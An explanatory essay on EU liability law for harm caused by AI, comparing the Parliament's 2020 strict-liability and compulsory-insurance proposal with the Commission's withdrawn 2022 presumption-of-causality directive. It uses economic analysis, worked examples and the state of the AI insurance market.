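# Strict liability or rebuttable presumptions for harm caused by AI

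## What a victim must prove, and what each rule makes operators do

Civil liability is the branch of private law that decides when a person who has suffered harm can make someone else pay for it. In the European Union most of it is national law. Member states share the Product Liability Directive, a 1985 EU law revised in 2024, which makes producers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault. For most other accidents, the rules differ from country to country. Artificial intelligence makes all of these rules harder to apply, because a machine that selects its own actions can hurt someone when no human was obviously doing anything wrong.

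EU lawmakers have considered two main approaches to harm caused by AI. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for damage the activity caused, no matter how careful the defendant was. Under fault-based liability, the victim receives compensation only if the defendant breached a duty of care and the breach caused the damage. The second approach keeps this rule but makes the victim's case easier to prove through rebuttable presumptions, which are facts the court takes as proved once certain conditions hold, unless the defendant disproves them. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI systems on a high-risk list that did not yet exist. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which never became law, would have kept fault-based liability and added a presumption of causality.

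### The elements of a claim

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the parts of a liability claim with a hypothetical accident. A fleet of autonomous cleaning robots works in a pedestrian area. One robot fails to recognise a pushchair in front of an advertising banner with similar colours, drives into it and slightly injures the baby.

Under plain fault-based liability, the family has to prove damage, fault and causation. Damage means a loss that the law compensates. A bodily injury and a broken pushchair clearly qualify, but purely financial losses do not qualify in every European country. Fault means that somebody breached a duty of care, for instance by not installing a safety update. Causation means that the fault led to the damage, and with AI this involves separate links. The missing update must have caused the robot to overlook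 the pushchair, and that error must have caused the injury.

| What someone must prove | Fault-based liability | Presumption of fault | Presumption of causality | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Victim | Victim | Victim | Victim |
| Fault | Victim | Defendant must disprove it | Victim, as a rule | Nobody |
| The fault led to the AI system's output | Victim | Victim | Defendant must disprove it | Nobody |
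| The AI system caused the damage | Victim | Victim | Victim | Victim |

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove fault but must still prove causation. The family would have to show that the robot hit the pushchair, but not why. How much this helps depends on how the legislature defines the risk, according to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts convened by the Commission. Motor vehicle statutes, for example, may require only that the car was "in operation" when the accident happened. Croatian law goes further and presumes that damage connected with a dangerous thing or activity resulted from it.

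Some European countries already use presumptions. Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia presume fault in general, and German law shifts the burden of proving causation in some medical malpractice cases. Who bears the burden of proof matters because a claim is usually all or nothing. Most European civil law systems traditionally require the judge to be close to certain, while common law systems require a probability above 50 percent. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies points out that a victim who misses the threshold on causation loses the whole case, even if the defendant was evidently negligent.

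### Why AI makes proof hard

Fernández Llorca and colleagues list what may have gone wrong. The robot's vision software may have mistaken the pushchair for part of the banner. A recent update may have raised the confidence the software needed before it treated something as an obstacle, because false alarms had been leaving patches of street dirty. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner to fool the camera. The city's contractor may have been slow to install a fix, or the employee watching the fleet from a control room may have been inattentive. The paper gives several other possible causes, and the possible defendants are the robot's manufacturer, the suppliers of its individual AI components, the city or its contractor, and the vandals.

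Suppose the family hires an expert who gets the logs, which often only the manufacturer holds. The expert might find that the pushchair is not on the robot's list of detected objects. That is useful evidence, but it does not explain the failure or rule out that the pushchair, left without its brake on, rolled into the robot. Even the people who built a complex trained model may be unable to say how its inputs combined to produce a given output, a problem known as opacity. In a second invented case, a delivery drone hits a child. If the drone runs on a single model that turns raw sensor data directly into rotor commands, it might keep no list of objects for anyone to inspect.

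Autonomy also makes fault hard to establish. If a developer used the best available knowledge and the system was lawful to sell, a bad choice the system later makes may not result from a design flaw. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies observes that the question then becomes whether it was careless to put the system on the market at all, or to use it in that setting. Courts have few established standards for deciding this. The defendant may also be able to show that the same robot would have stopped in time in slightly different lighting.

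When many parties are involved, the victim may not know whom to sue. If several parties could have caused the harm and nobody can tell which one did, some European legal systems hold none of them liable. Most hold all of them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them.

The robot and drone cases are hypothetical, and the researchers deliberately picked hard ones, with no insurer and a victim who sues the makers of AI components. The cases show how a claim can fail, but not how often claims do. They also show a limit of strict liability. An operator that has paid the victim will probably try to recover the money from its suppliers, which is called recourse. Someone still has to prove a fault or a defect in that second dispute, though the victim no longer has to pay for the technical argument.

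### Care and activity

The European Parliament gave liability two roles, compensating people who have suffered harm and giving everyone else an economic reason to avoid causing it. A rule can fulfil the second role without the first. If a fault rule led every operator to take proper care, some accidents would still happen, and their victims would receive nothing.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) set out what became the standard economic account of deterrence. It distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Under a fault-based rule, which economists usually call negligence, a driver who takes due care never pays for an accident. The driver therefore considers only the pleasure of a trip when deciding whether to make it, and some people will drive on a whim even though each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, the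 same driver expects to pay for the accidents that careful driving still causes, and so makes the trip only if it is worth more than that expected cost.

In Shavell's notation, *x* is the level of care, *y* the amount of activity, *a(x, y)* the benefit to the person doing it, net of the cost of care, and *l(x)* the expected accident loss per unit of activity. Society wants to maximise

*a(x, y) − y · l(x)*.

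Under strict liability, the injurer pays all the losses and therefore maximises this expression. Under the fault rule, an injurer who meets the legal standard of care owes nothing, so the second term drops out and the injurer expands the activity until one more unit brings no further benefit. The same thing happens to businesses through their prices. A careful taxi firm has no liability costs under the fault rule, so its fares are too low and it carries too many passengers.

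Shavell concludes that strict liability is better than the fault rule, and that the fault rule is better than no liability. This ranking holds for accidents between strangers in which the victim's own behaviour makes little difference, but it is weaker in other cases. Customers who correctly judge a product's risks will buy the right amount of it under either strict liability or the fault rule. When victims also influence the risk, no liability rule gets both sides' behaviour right, because that would require the injurer and the victim each to bear the entire loss. The ranking therefore applies well to the baby in the pushchair but poorly to a professional who misuses an AI tool.

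### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a trip by an autonomous delivery vehicle earns its operator 4. The operator can take a precaution that costs 2 and reduces the expected harm to bystanders from 10 to 5. We assume for now that courts judge accurately, operators can pay whatever they owe, and every victim files a claim.

Under the fault rule, a careless operator expects to pay 10, while a careful one pays only 2 for the precaution. The operator therefore takes care, runs the trip and keeps 2. Society gains 4 from the trip but spends 2 on the precaution and suffers expected harm of 5, a net loss of 3. Under strict liability, a careful operator expects to pay 7, which covers both the precaution and the remaining harm. This is more than the 4 gained from the trip, so the operator cancels it, which is the best outcome available.

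If the trip earned 8, the operator would run it under both rules, with the same precaution and the same expected harm, and society would gain 1. The rules would differ in who bears the remaining harm of 5. Injured bystanders would bear it under the fault rule, because nobody was careless, while the operator would have to pay them under strict liability.

If courts make mistakes and victims of carelessness win only one case in ten, a careless operator's expected liability falls from 10 to 1. The precaution costs 2, so the operator stops taking it, and the trip, which earns 4, now causes society a net loss of 6. A presumption that raises the victims' success rate to one in two lifts expected liability to 5, and the operator takes the precaution again. The trip still runs, at a net loss to society of 3. A presumption can therefore restore the incentive to be careful, but it leaves the incentive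 to operate too much unchanged.

The threshold in this example is one case in five, where expected liability equals the cost of the precaution. *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2022) derives the general condition. If evidence is perfect, shifting the burden of proving fault does not affect the level of care. If victims struggle to prove fault, a presumption of fault strengthens the incentive to take care, as long as false evidence is rarer than missing evidence.

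Guerra and colleagues also find that a presumption of fault becomes more like strict liability as proof gets harder, because careful defendants cannot clear themselves. In the example, if careful operators had to pay in more than two accidents out of five, the trip that earns 4 would no longer be worth running.

Strict liability also deters less when evidence is poor, because victims must still prove causation. Taking care halves the operator's expected bill under strict liability but eliminates it under the fault rule. In this example, operators under strict liability would run the trip without taking care once fewer than two in five victims recovered damages, whereas the fault rule would keep them careful until fewer than one in five victims of carelessness did. Victims should succeed more often under strict liability because they have less to prove, but its advantage depends on their doing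 so. Deterrence weakens in much the same way when an operator is too poor to pay in full.

*Burden of Proof and Strict Liability* (Gómez, 2001) argues that strict liability and a presumption of fault suit different activities, and that the Spanish Supreme Court was wrong to treat them for so long as nearly the same thing. Strict liability is most useful where an activity stays dangerous even when people do it carefully, because the amount of activity then matters. But an accident in such an activity is weak evidence of carelessness, so it is a poor reason to presume fault. The case for shifting the burden of proof to the defendant is strongest where accidents rarely happen without carelessness, or where the defendant can produce the evidence much more cheaply than the victim.

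Gómez turns this into a test that aims to keep the cost of producing evidence low. The test multiplies three ratios: how much more likely an accident is with carelessness than with care, how common carelessness is relative to care, and how much evidence costs the victim relative to the defendant. If the product exceeds 1, the defendant should bear the burden of proof. In the delivery example, if every accident does the same amount of harm, carelessness doubles the chance of an accident. If one operator in ten is careless, the second ratio is one to nine, so the burden should shift only if evidence costs the victim more than four and a half times what it costs the operator. A gap that large is plausible when the system is opaque and its logs sit on the company's servers. An autonomous vehicle could therefore qualify for strict liability because of its residual danger and for a presumption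 of fault because of who holds the data, but each argument needs its own evidence.

At EU level, choosing between strict liability and rebuttable presumptions involves three institutions. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, can request a law, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose one of this kind. The proposal becomes law only if the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on the same text.

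## The Parliament's 2020 proposal for strict liability and compulsory insurance

The proposal grew out of an earlier debate about robots, in which the European Parliament voted in February 2017 by 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law on robots (*Civil law rules on robotics*, 2017). Parliament wanted compulsory insurance backed by a fund. It left the Commission to decide whether liability should be strict or should fall on whoever was best able to manage the risk. It also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they caused.

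The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought electronic personhood unnecessary, because the law can hold existing people and companies responsible. Its 2019 report recommended strict liability for technology that runs outside private spaces and may typically cause significant harm, such as AI-driven robots on a street. The liability would fall on the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution along these lines by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It annexed a complete draft regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state.

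### Who pays under the draft regulation

The European Parliament compares the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car, since both control something that puts other people at risk. It recognises two kinds of operator. The frontend operator benefits from the system's use and has some control over the risk, like the contractor that runs the fleet of street-cleaning robots. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support. A backend operator that counts as a producer under the Product Liability Directive is liable under that law instead.

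Under Article 4, the operator of a system on the Parliament's high-risk list is liable for any harm the system causes. The operator cannot avoid liability by proving that it was careful or by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Its one general defence is force majeure, which the draft does not define but usually means an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.

Article 10 reduces the payment if the victim, or someone for whom the victim is responsible, contributed to the harm. The operator is freed from paying only if that person is solely to blame. In the pushchair accident, parents who left the brake off might receive less for the broken pushchair. Read literally, the article would not reduce the baby's claim, because a baby is not responsible for its parents. Both sides may use the system's data to argue over who contributed to the harm.

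If there are several operators, Article 11 makes them jointly and severally liable. Suppose the family wins EUR 100,000 from the contractor, and a court finds that the contractor had 30 percent of the control over the risk and the backend operator had 70 percent. Under Article 12, the contractor can recover EUR 70,000 from the backend operator once it has paid the family in full. If the backend operator is bankrupt, the contractor bears the whole sum. The contractor can also seek recourse against the producer if the robot was defective. The Expert Group would have made only the operator with more control strictly liable. Bertolini (2025) also prefers a single responsible operator in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*.

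Victims have 30 years from the date of a bodily injury to bring a claim under the strict liability rule. For property, the limit is 10 years from the damage or 30 years from the operation that caused it, whichever ends first. The long period helps people whose injuries have delayed consequences. It can also expose insurers to claims decades after they collected the premium.

### The missing list

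The strict liability and compulsory insurance rules in Article 4 cover only the systems and sectors listed in an annex, but the adopted text has "[...]" where the annex should be.

An earlier draft, proposed to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in May 2020 by Axel Voss, the member who led the work, listed five entries: drones, vehicles at the two highest levels of automation, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous devices for cleaning public places. The robot that hit the pushchair would have qualified under that draft, but it is unclear whether it would under the adopted version.

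The definition of high risk gives limited guidance. A system must have a significant potential to cause harm at random and in ways that exceed reasonable expectations. The European Parliament explains that most of the people at risk must be unknown when the system starts operating, like passers-by on a public square and unlike hospital patients, who have usually consented to surgery. A surgical robot whose mistakes can kill could therefore stay off the list.

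The Commission would review the list at least every six months and could amend it unless the Parliament or the Council objected. Any change would take effect six months after adoption. The resolution suggests strict liability for dangerous systems not yet on the list if they cause repeated serious incidents, with retroactive effect from the first one. But the articles of the draft regulation contain no such rule. If they did, some operators would be strictly liable for harm from a period when they had no duty to insure.

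### Presumed fault for every other system

The Parliament expected the vast majority of AI systems to perform trivial tasks with little or no risk. For AI systems not listed as high-risk, Article 8 keeps fault-based liability but presumes that the operator was at fault. The draft therefore combines strict and fault-based liability, with strict liability as the exception.

| | System on the Parliament's high-risk list | Any other AI system |
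|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability | Fault-based liability with a presumption of fault |
| Can the operator escape by proving care? | No | Yes |
| Amount of compensation | Capped by the draft regulation | National law |
| Time limit for injury claims | 30 years | National law |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | No |

An operator can rebut the presumption by proving that someone activated the system without the operator's knowledge, even though it had taken all reasonable and necessary measures to prevent this. Otherwise it must prove that it chose a suitable system for the task, put it into operation properly, monitored it, and regularly installed all available updates. Because the article requires all four steps, an operator that skipped one update would, on a strict reading, fail this second test even if the update had nothing to do with the accident.

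The draft's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, make the test much easier for the operator to meet. A court should presume that the operator chose the system well if it had a suitable certificate. It should presume proper supervision if the operator proves that it monitored the system regularly and told the manufacturer about irregularities, and proper maintenance if the operator installed every update. A company with a certificate, a monitoring log and a complete update history would probably escape liability, and the injured person would have to look for a defect and sue the producer. The rules reward these precautions but do little to encourage others, such as running the robots when fewer people are about.

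Article 8, which covers ordinary AI systems, comes close to strict liability in one case. If a hacker modifies a system and causes harm, the operator must compensate the victim whenever the hacker cannot be traced or has no money.

### What the caps do

Article 5 limits what the operator of a listed system pays: EUR 2 million for death or injury, and EUR 1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss. When one operation harms several people and their combined compensation exceeds the maximum, each payment shrinks in proportion. If *Lᵢ* is one victim's loss, *L* the total loss and *C* the cap, and *L* is larger than *C*, that victim receives

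*Lᵢ × C / L*.

If a delivery vehicle on the list injures five people in one accident and each loses EUR 1 million, the total loss is EUR 5 million. The cap is EUR 2 million, so each person receives EUR 400,000. The victims bear the other EUR 3 million unless they have another claim.

The Parliament probably did not intend this. A recital justifies the low ceiling on the ground that the draft concerns harm to "a single person", which suggests a separate limit of EUR 2 million for each victim. The confusion probably comes from the May 2020 version, in which Voss proposed totals of EUR 10 million for death and injury and EUR 2 million for property, shared among all victims of an operation. Under those limits, the five people would have received their full EUR 5 million. The Parliament reworded the amounts to refer to one affected person but kept the rule for sharing out a "maximum total". Still,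 EUR 400,000 is the better reading, because the articles contain the binding rules and recitals only help to interpret them.

The caps also weaken deterrence, because under strict liability operators weigh all the harm they cause only if they have to pay for all of it. Suppose the five-victim accident has a one percent chance of happening each year. The expected harm is EUR 50,000 a year, but the operator expects to pay only EUR 20,000. It would refuse to spend EUR 30,000 on a precaution that removes the risk, though society would gain from it. Softer bumpers that cut the number of victims from five to two would reduce the harm by EUR 3 million per accident, but the operator would still owe EUR 2 million.

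Article 6 limits compensation further. If the victim dies, the operator owes medical costs and lost earnings from before the death, funeral costs, and maintenance for anyone the victim had a legal duty to support. If the victim dies instantly and has no dependants, the operator owes little more than funeral costs.

Article 2(3) still allows other claims against the operator, under contracts and under rules on product liability, consumer protection, discrimination, labour and the environment. An injured customer or employee might recover the remaining EUR 600,000 this way, but a passer-by usually has no contract with the operator. The victims could also sue the producer, since the draft covers only claims against operators. They would then have to prove a defect, and strict liability was supposed to spare them that kind of technical dispute. Article 2(3) does not mention ordinary fault-based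 claims under national law, so a court would have to decide whether those are still allowed.

Article 9 leaves compensation for systems off the list to national law, so a person injured by a supposedly less dangerous system could receive more than someone injured by a listed one, unless the operator proved that it was careful. In 2017 the European Parliament had opposed any limit on compensation for personal harm based solely on the fact that a machine caused it. The best argument for the 2020 caps is that they make the risk easier to insure.

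### Operators that cannot pay

Strict liability does little for victims if the operator cannot pay for the harm. If a company with EUR 200,000 in assets causes EUR 1 million of harm, the victim can recover at most EUR 200,000 from it. The company also has little incentive to prevent losses beyond that amount, because it cannot lose more than its assets. An entrepreneur could limit liability further by putting each risky machine into a separate small company.

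Compulsory insurance addresses both problems. The victim can collect from the insurer, and the operator has to pay for the risk in advance through its premium. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies notes that lawyers usually defend compulsory insurance as protection against insolvency, whereas economists stress that it makes operators bear the costs of their activity. The premium encourages care only if the insurer charges careful operators less than careless ones. If it charges everyone the same, an insured operator has less reason to be careful than one that pays for accidents itself.

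Article 4 of the draft regulation requires frontend operators of listed systems to hold liability insurance that covers the capped amounts. Backend operators need business or product liability cover. Existing compulsory insurance counts if it is sufficient, so the owner of a self-driving car might not need a second policy. Voluntary corporate insurance funds count too, which would let a large company rely on its own reserves. The Expert Group had suggested that victims might be able to sue the insurer directly in situations resembling road traffic. The draft regulation does not give victims this right, and it sets no penalty for operators that fail to insure.

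The Expert Group also warned against imposing insurance automatically. Insurers estimate future losses from past claims, and a new technology has few. If the law requires a policy that nobody will sell, it effectively bans the technology. The group mentioned caps as a partial remedy, along with letting operators provide other financial security.

In his 2020 draft, Voss was confident that insurers would develop whatever cover was needed. By the final resolution later that year, members of the European Parliament feared that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would produce uniform policies at disproportionately high premiums, and that operators would buy the cheapest cover instead of the best. They asked the Commission to work with insurers on better data and products, and to study whether insurance could attach to the product rather than to the responsible person.

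### Compensation funds

Even a good insurance requirement leaves some victims without an insurer to pay them, because an operator may fail to insure, or a drone may injure someone and fly off before anyone identifies it. EU law requires a body that compensates victims of road accidents involving uninsured or unidentified vehicles. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended a similar fund wherever the law makes insurance for new technology compulsory.

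In 2017, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a permanent fund of this kind, either a single fund for all autonomous robots or one for each category, financed by a one-off fee or regular contributions. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contributed might receive limited liability in return, and a public register would link each robot to its fund.

By 2020 most of this was gone. In paragraph 25 of the resolution, the Parliament rejected an EU-level compensation scheme "funded with public money". Voss had argued in his draft that such a scheme would burden taxpayers unnecessarily. Recital 22 only encourages member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as an accident with many victims whose losses far exceed the caps. It adds that special funds could also help people harmed by a system that belongs on the high-risk list but is not on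 it yet. The five injured people could ask such a fund for help, but no country would have to create one.

The objection about taxpayers does not apply to a fund that operators pay for, which is what the 2017 resolution had suggested. The 2020 draft copied compulsory insurance from motor law but left out the guarantee fund that supports it, without explaining why.

### Would anyone sell the insurance?

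Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, had already objected to a blanket compulsory insurance scheme for robot producers on the day of the 2017 vote, according to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017). The insurance market has since developed in two directions, and most of the evidence comes from the United States.

Many insurers are trying to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, which generally cover it because they do not mention it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Berkley, an American insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for policies that protect directors and professionals. AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from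 corporate policies*. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, released an optional exclusion for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or similar content). The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects this exclusion to spread widely.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and US state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. But in July 2026 Insurance Journal found that insurers were still deciding whether to use the exclusions, and that customers might resist them when renewing their policies.

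Other insurers have started to sell AI cover. The start-up Armilla launched a dedicated policy with the London insurance market Lloyd's, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. CSIS puts the highest limits for such specialist products at $25 million to $50 million per customer. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries by the Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, over 90 percent were interested in insurance for generative AI, and two thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it.

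The Geneva Association attributes the industry's caution to scarce loss data, potentially huge losses, and the difficulty of checking how a customer manages its AI. It considers AI built for narrow tasks much easier to insure, because its failures are more predictable and the rules on liability are clearer. The first loss records will not help the Parliament's scheme much. The scheme would require companies that deploy AI to buy insurance, but these companies barely appear in a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits described in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026).

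Compulsory cover nevertheless looks feasible for the machines on Voss's list. Most of them do fairly narrow jobs, motor insurance already exists, and the Parliament's caps are far below the limits that specialist insurers now offer. Much of the American retreat concerns generative AI and professional liability, so it is weak evidence that insurers would refuse to cover injuries caused by a street-cleaning robot. The cost of such a policy is much less clear, and a small operator might still be unable to afford it.

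Many accidents at once pose a harder problem. The caps apply to each operation, a term the draft does not define, rather than to each software fault. If one faulty update made 1,000 vehicles crash and each crash counted as a separate operation, the injury claims alone could reach EUR 2 billion. CSIS warns that insurers cannot yet price such correlated failures, and wants the US government to prepare a public backstop modelled on the one for nuclear accidents. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies pointed to the same nuclear arrangement in 2019 as a way to cover catastrophic losses. Under the Parliament's draft, victims would depend on their own government choosing to set up a fund after the crashes.

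## The Commission's 2022 proposal for a presumption of causality

The European Commission responded to the Parliament's request on 28 September 2022 by proposing the AI Liability Directive. Unlike the regulation the Parliament had drafted, a directive works through the national laws that member states pass to implement it. The Commission kept national fault-based liability and tried to make fault and causation easier to prove. It did not propose strict liability, caps or compulsory insurance.

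### Why the Commission preferred easier proof

The Commission chose to ease the burden of proof first and decide about strict liability after a review. It compared this with two other options, which were to ease the burden of proof alone, or to ease it and also introduce strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, possibly with compulsory insurance.

The Commission wanted people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. Someone hit by a cleaning robot may have to explain how a trained model works internally, while someone hit by an ordinary street sweeper does not. Easier proof would close that gap. Strict liability for the robot alone, or the presumption of fault in the Parliament's draft, could give the robot's victim more protection than the sweeper's. The Commission also worried that reversing the burden of proof would expose companies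 to more liability and slow the adoption of AI.

Another argument was that strict liability would be premature, because the machines that might justify it, those that could injure any member of the public, were not yet widely on sale. A legislature would have had to define these machines in advance, and the Parliament had left its annex for doing so empty.

The Commission received 233 responses to its public consultation. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, but most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. More businesses, particularly smaller ones, supported easing the burden of proof, as long as it did not shift completely.

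The Commission scored the option with immediate strict liability slightly lower than the other two, at 21 points against 24 for each of them. It deducted one point for legal certainty and one for proportionality, mainly because it was not yet clear which technologies strict liability should cover or whether easier proof would be enough. It deducted a third for coherence because AI might face harsher rules than equivalent technology without AI. All three options got the same score for preventing uncompensated harm, although the Commission thought strict liability might do this better.

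The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022) rated a draft of this analysis "positive with reservations". The board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, had asked for a better explanation of why strict liability was not the preferred option.

Insurance costs were too small to explain why the Commission chose a presumption of causality over strict liability. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) estimates that easing the burden of proof would add EUR 5.35 million to EUR 16.1 million a year to liability premiums across the EU. Its highest estimate for strict liability with compulsory insurance was EUR 37.57 million, less than a tenth of one percent of the EUR 42 billion that Europeans already paid for general liability insurance. These figures are rough because the Commission had almost no loss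 data. It instead assumed that AI-related premiums would rise by 15 percent with an eased burden of proof and by 35 percent with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

Article 5 scheduled the review for five years after the deadline for national implementation, which was two years after the directive took effect. An EU strict liability rule would therefore have been about seven years away, plus the time needed to pass a new law. Meanwhile, the Commission would have collected data on AI incidents, and insurers would have built up loss records. People injured in those years by a system that was dangerous even when used carefully would have had to rely on fault, a product defect or any strict liability rules their country already had.

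### Getting the evidence

Suppose the family from the pushchair accident suspects that the city's contractor had not cleaned the robot's sensors. We assume the robot counts as a high-risk system under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on the safety of AI systems. The contractor is then its deployer ("user" in the proposal).

Under Article 3, the family could ask the contractor for the maintenance records before suing anyone. If the contractor refused, the family could ask a court to order disclosure, but it would need enough facts to make a claim plausible. Once the family had sued, and had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the contractor, it could also seek it from companies it had not sued, such as the robot's provider. The court would have to limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

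If the contractor was a defendant and disobeyed the court's order, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care in the way the evidence was meant to prove. If that duty included cleaning the sensors, the court would presume that they were dirty, and the contractor could rebut this by showing that they were clean. Refusing the family's private request would not trigger the presumption, nor would disobedience by a company that was not being sued.

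The rule applied only to evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that had kept no records would have had nothing to withhold. The Commission expected the rule to encourage good record-keeping, because a company with complete logs can show that it met its legal duties. That incentive works for careful companies, but a careless one might prefer to have no logs, unless national law allowed the court to hold their absence against it.

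### What the court would presume

Article 4 would then have helped with causation, if the family met three conditions:

1. The contractor was at fault, either because the family proved it or because the court presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage.
2. In the circumstances, it was reasonably likely that the fault influenced what the robot did or failed to do.
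3. The robot's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage.

The court would then presume that the dirty sensors made the robot overlook the pushchair. The family would still have to prove that the robot hit the pushchair and injured the baby. The summary of the impact assessment describes a broader rule, under which courts would presume that a breach of the AI Act's safety requirements caused the damage itself.

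The second condition excludes faults that have little to do with the accident. A link is reasonably likely if the contractor ran the robot outside its permitted area and the accident happened there, but the presumption does not apply if the contractor only forgot to register the robot with an authority. When the presumption applies, the family would not have to explain how the model turned a dirty sensor into a wrong decision, which is often the most expensive part of the case. Assuming that its measures would halve the extra cost of technical experts in AI cases, the Commission estimated that victims would save about EUR 2,000 per case on average.

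The conditions differed by type of system and user. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, the court would apply the presumption unless the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other AI systems, the court would apply it only if it found the link excessively difficult to prove. Article 3 gave victims no right to disclosure for these other systems. Someone using an AI system privately would face the presumption only if they had materially interfered with its operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so. The presumption would not apply, for example, to a person who only switched on a robot lawnmower as intended.

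A defendant could also rebut the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. The contractor, for example, might prove that a passer-by had shoved the robot into the pushchair. If the system was high-risk, the contractor could also hand over its logs and argue that the family could now prove the causal link without the presumption. The Commission intended this option to reward disclosure. If the family could not afford an expert to read the logs, the success of that argument would depend largely on what a judge considered "reasonably accessible".

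The proposal excluded cases in which an AI system only gives advice and a human then acts on it. If a doctor follows a mistaken AI diagnosis, the Commission reasoned, the harm can still be traced to a human decision, so the patient does not need a presumption of causality.

### How much the presumption helps

A victim's chance of winning can be written as

*P = f × o × d*,

where *f* is the chance of proving fault, *o* the chance of then linking the fault to the AI system's output, and *d* the chance of then linking the output to the damage. Suppose these are 50, 20 and 90 percent. The victim wins 9 percent of the time. If the presumption raises *o* to 80 percent, the victim wins 36 percent of the time.

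In the earlier delivery example, the operator took the precaution once victims of carelessness won more than one case in five, so the presumption would make it careful again. But if fault is also hard to prove and *f* is only 20 percent, the presumption raises the victim's chances to only about 14 percent, and the operator stays careless. Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only the last link and would win 90 percent of the time. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the presumption of causality works well only if disclosure or some other source of evidence has already made fault provable.

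The proposal might also have helped insurers. An insurer that had paid a victim and taken over the claim could have used the same disclosure rules and presumptions against whoever was at fault. Easier recourse could have made strict liability cheaper to insure, so the Commission's tools would have been useful even under the Parliament's scheme.

### Fault and the AI Act

The proposal did not define fault. In claims against the provider of a high-risk system, however, the presumption of causality would apply only if the provider had broken any of the AI Act's requirements on training data quality, transparency, human oversight, or accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, or had failed to correct or recall a system that did not comply with the Act. In deciding whether the provider had complied, the court would have to consider how the provider had managed risks.

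For deployers, by contrast, fault included ignoring the instructions for use or feeding the system irrelevant data, and it could also include breaching other duties in EU or national law.

Oddly, the provider of a high-risk AI system could face the presumption only after breaching a listed duty, while the provider of an ordinary system could face it after breaching any duty meant to prevent the damage, including a general duty of care under national law. Victims of high-risk systems did get disclosure and an otherwise easier route to the presumption, and they could still bring an ordinary negligence claim without it.

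The link to the AI Act also meant that changes to the Act would affect liability. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but a package of simplifications postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced that Parliament had approved the package in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave its final approval later that month.

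If the AI Liability Directive had been in force, the delay to the AI Act's requirements would have weakened disclosure first, because companies would not yet have had to keep many of the records that victims needed. The effect on fault is less clear. Read literally, the short list restricts only claims against providers already subject to the AI Act's requirements. Until those requirements applied, victims could probably have relied on national duties of care, which are vaguer and give courts little guidance on AI. The presumption would still have been available, but harder to invoke. The delay would not have affected the Parliament's strict liability rule, which did not depend on AI Act duties.

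### The withdrawal

Parliament and the Council never agreed on a text. In its opinion on the proposal, Parliament's Internal Market Committee said the directive was premature. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both explanations may be true. A new proposal would need a change of mind in the Council if governments were the obstacle, whereas the Commission would first have to change its own priorities if simplification was the main motive. There is some evidence that governments were reluctant. When the Commission was preparing the proposal, authorities from only five member states answered its consultation, and most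 governments preferred to wait and see.

On 3 December 2025 the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee refused to support a court challenge to the withdrawal. This left supporters of the directive trying to persuade the Commission to propose it again. Members called for its revival in written question E-10-2026-003743, and Parliament debated the dispute in plenary on 22 October 2026.

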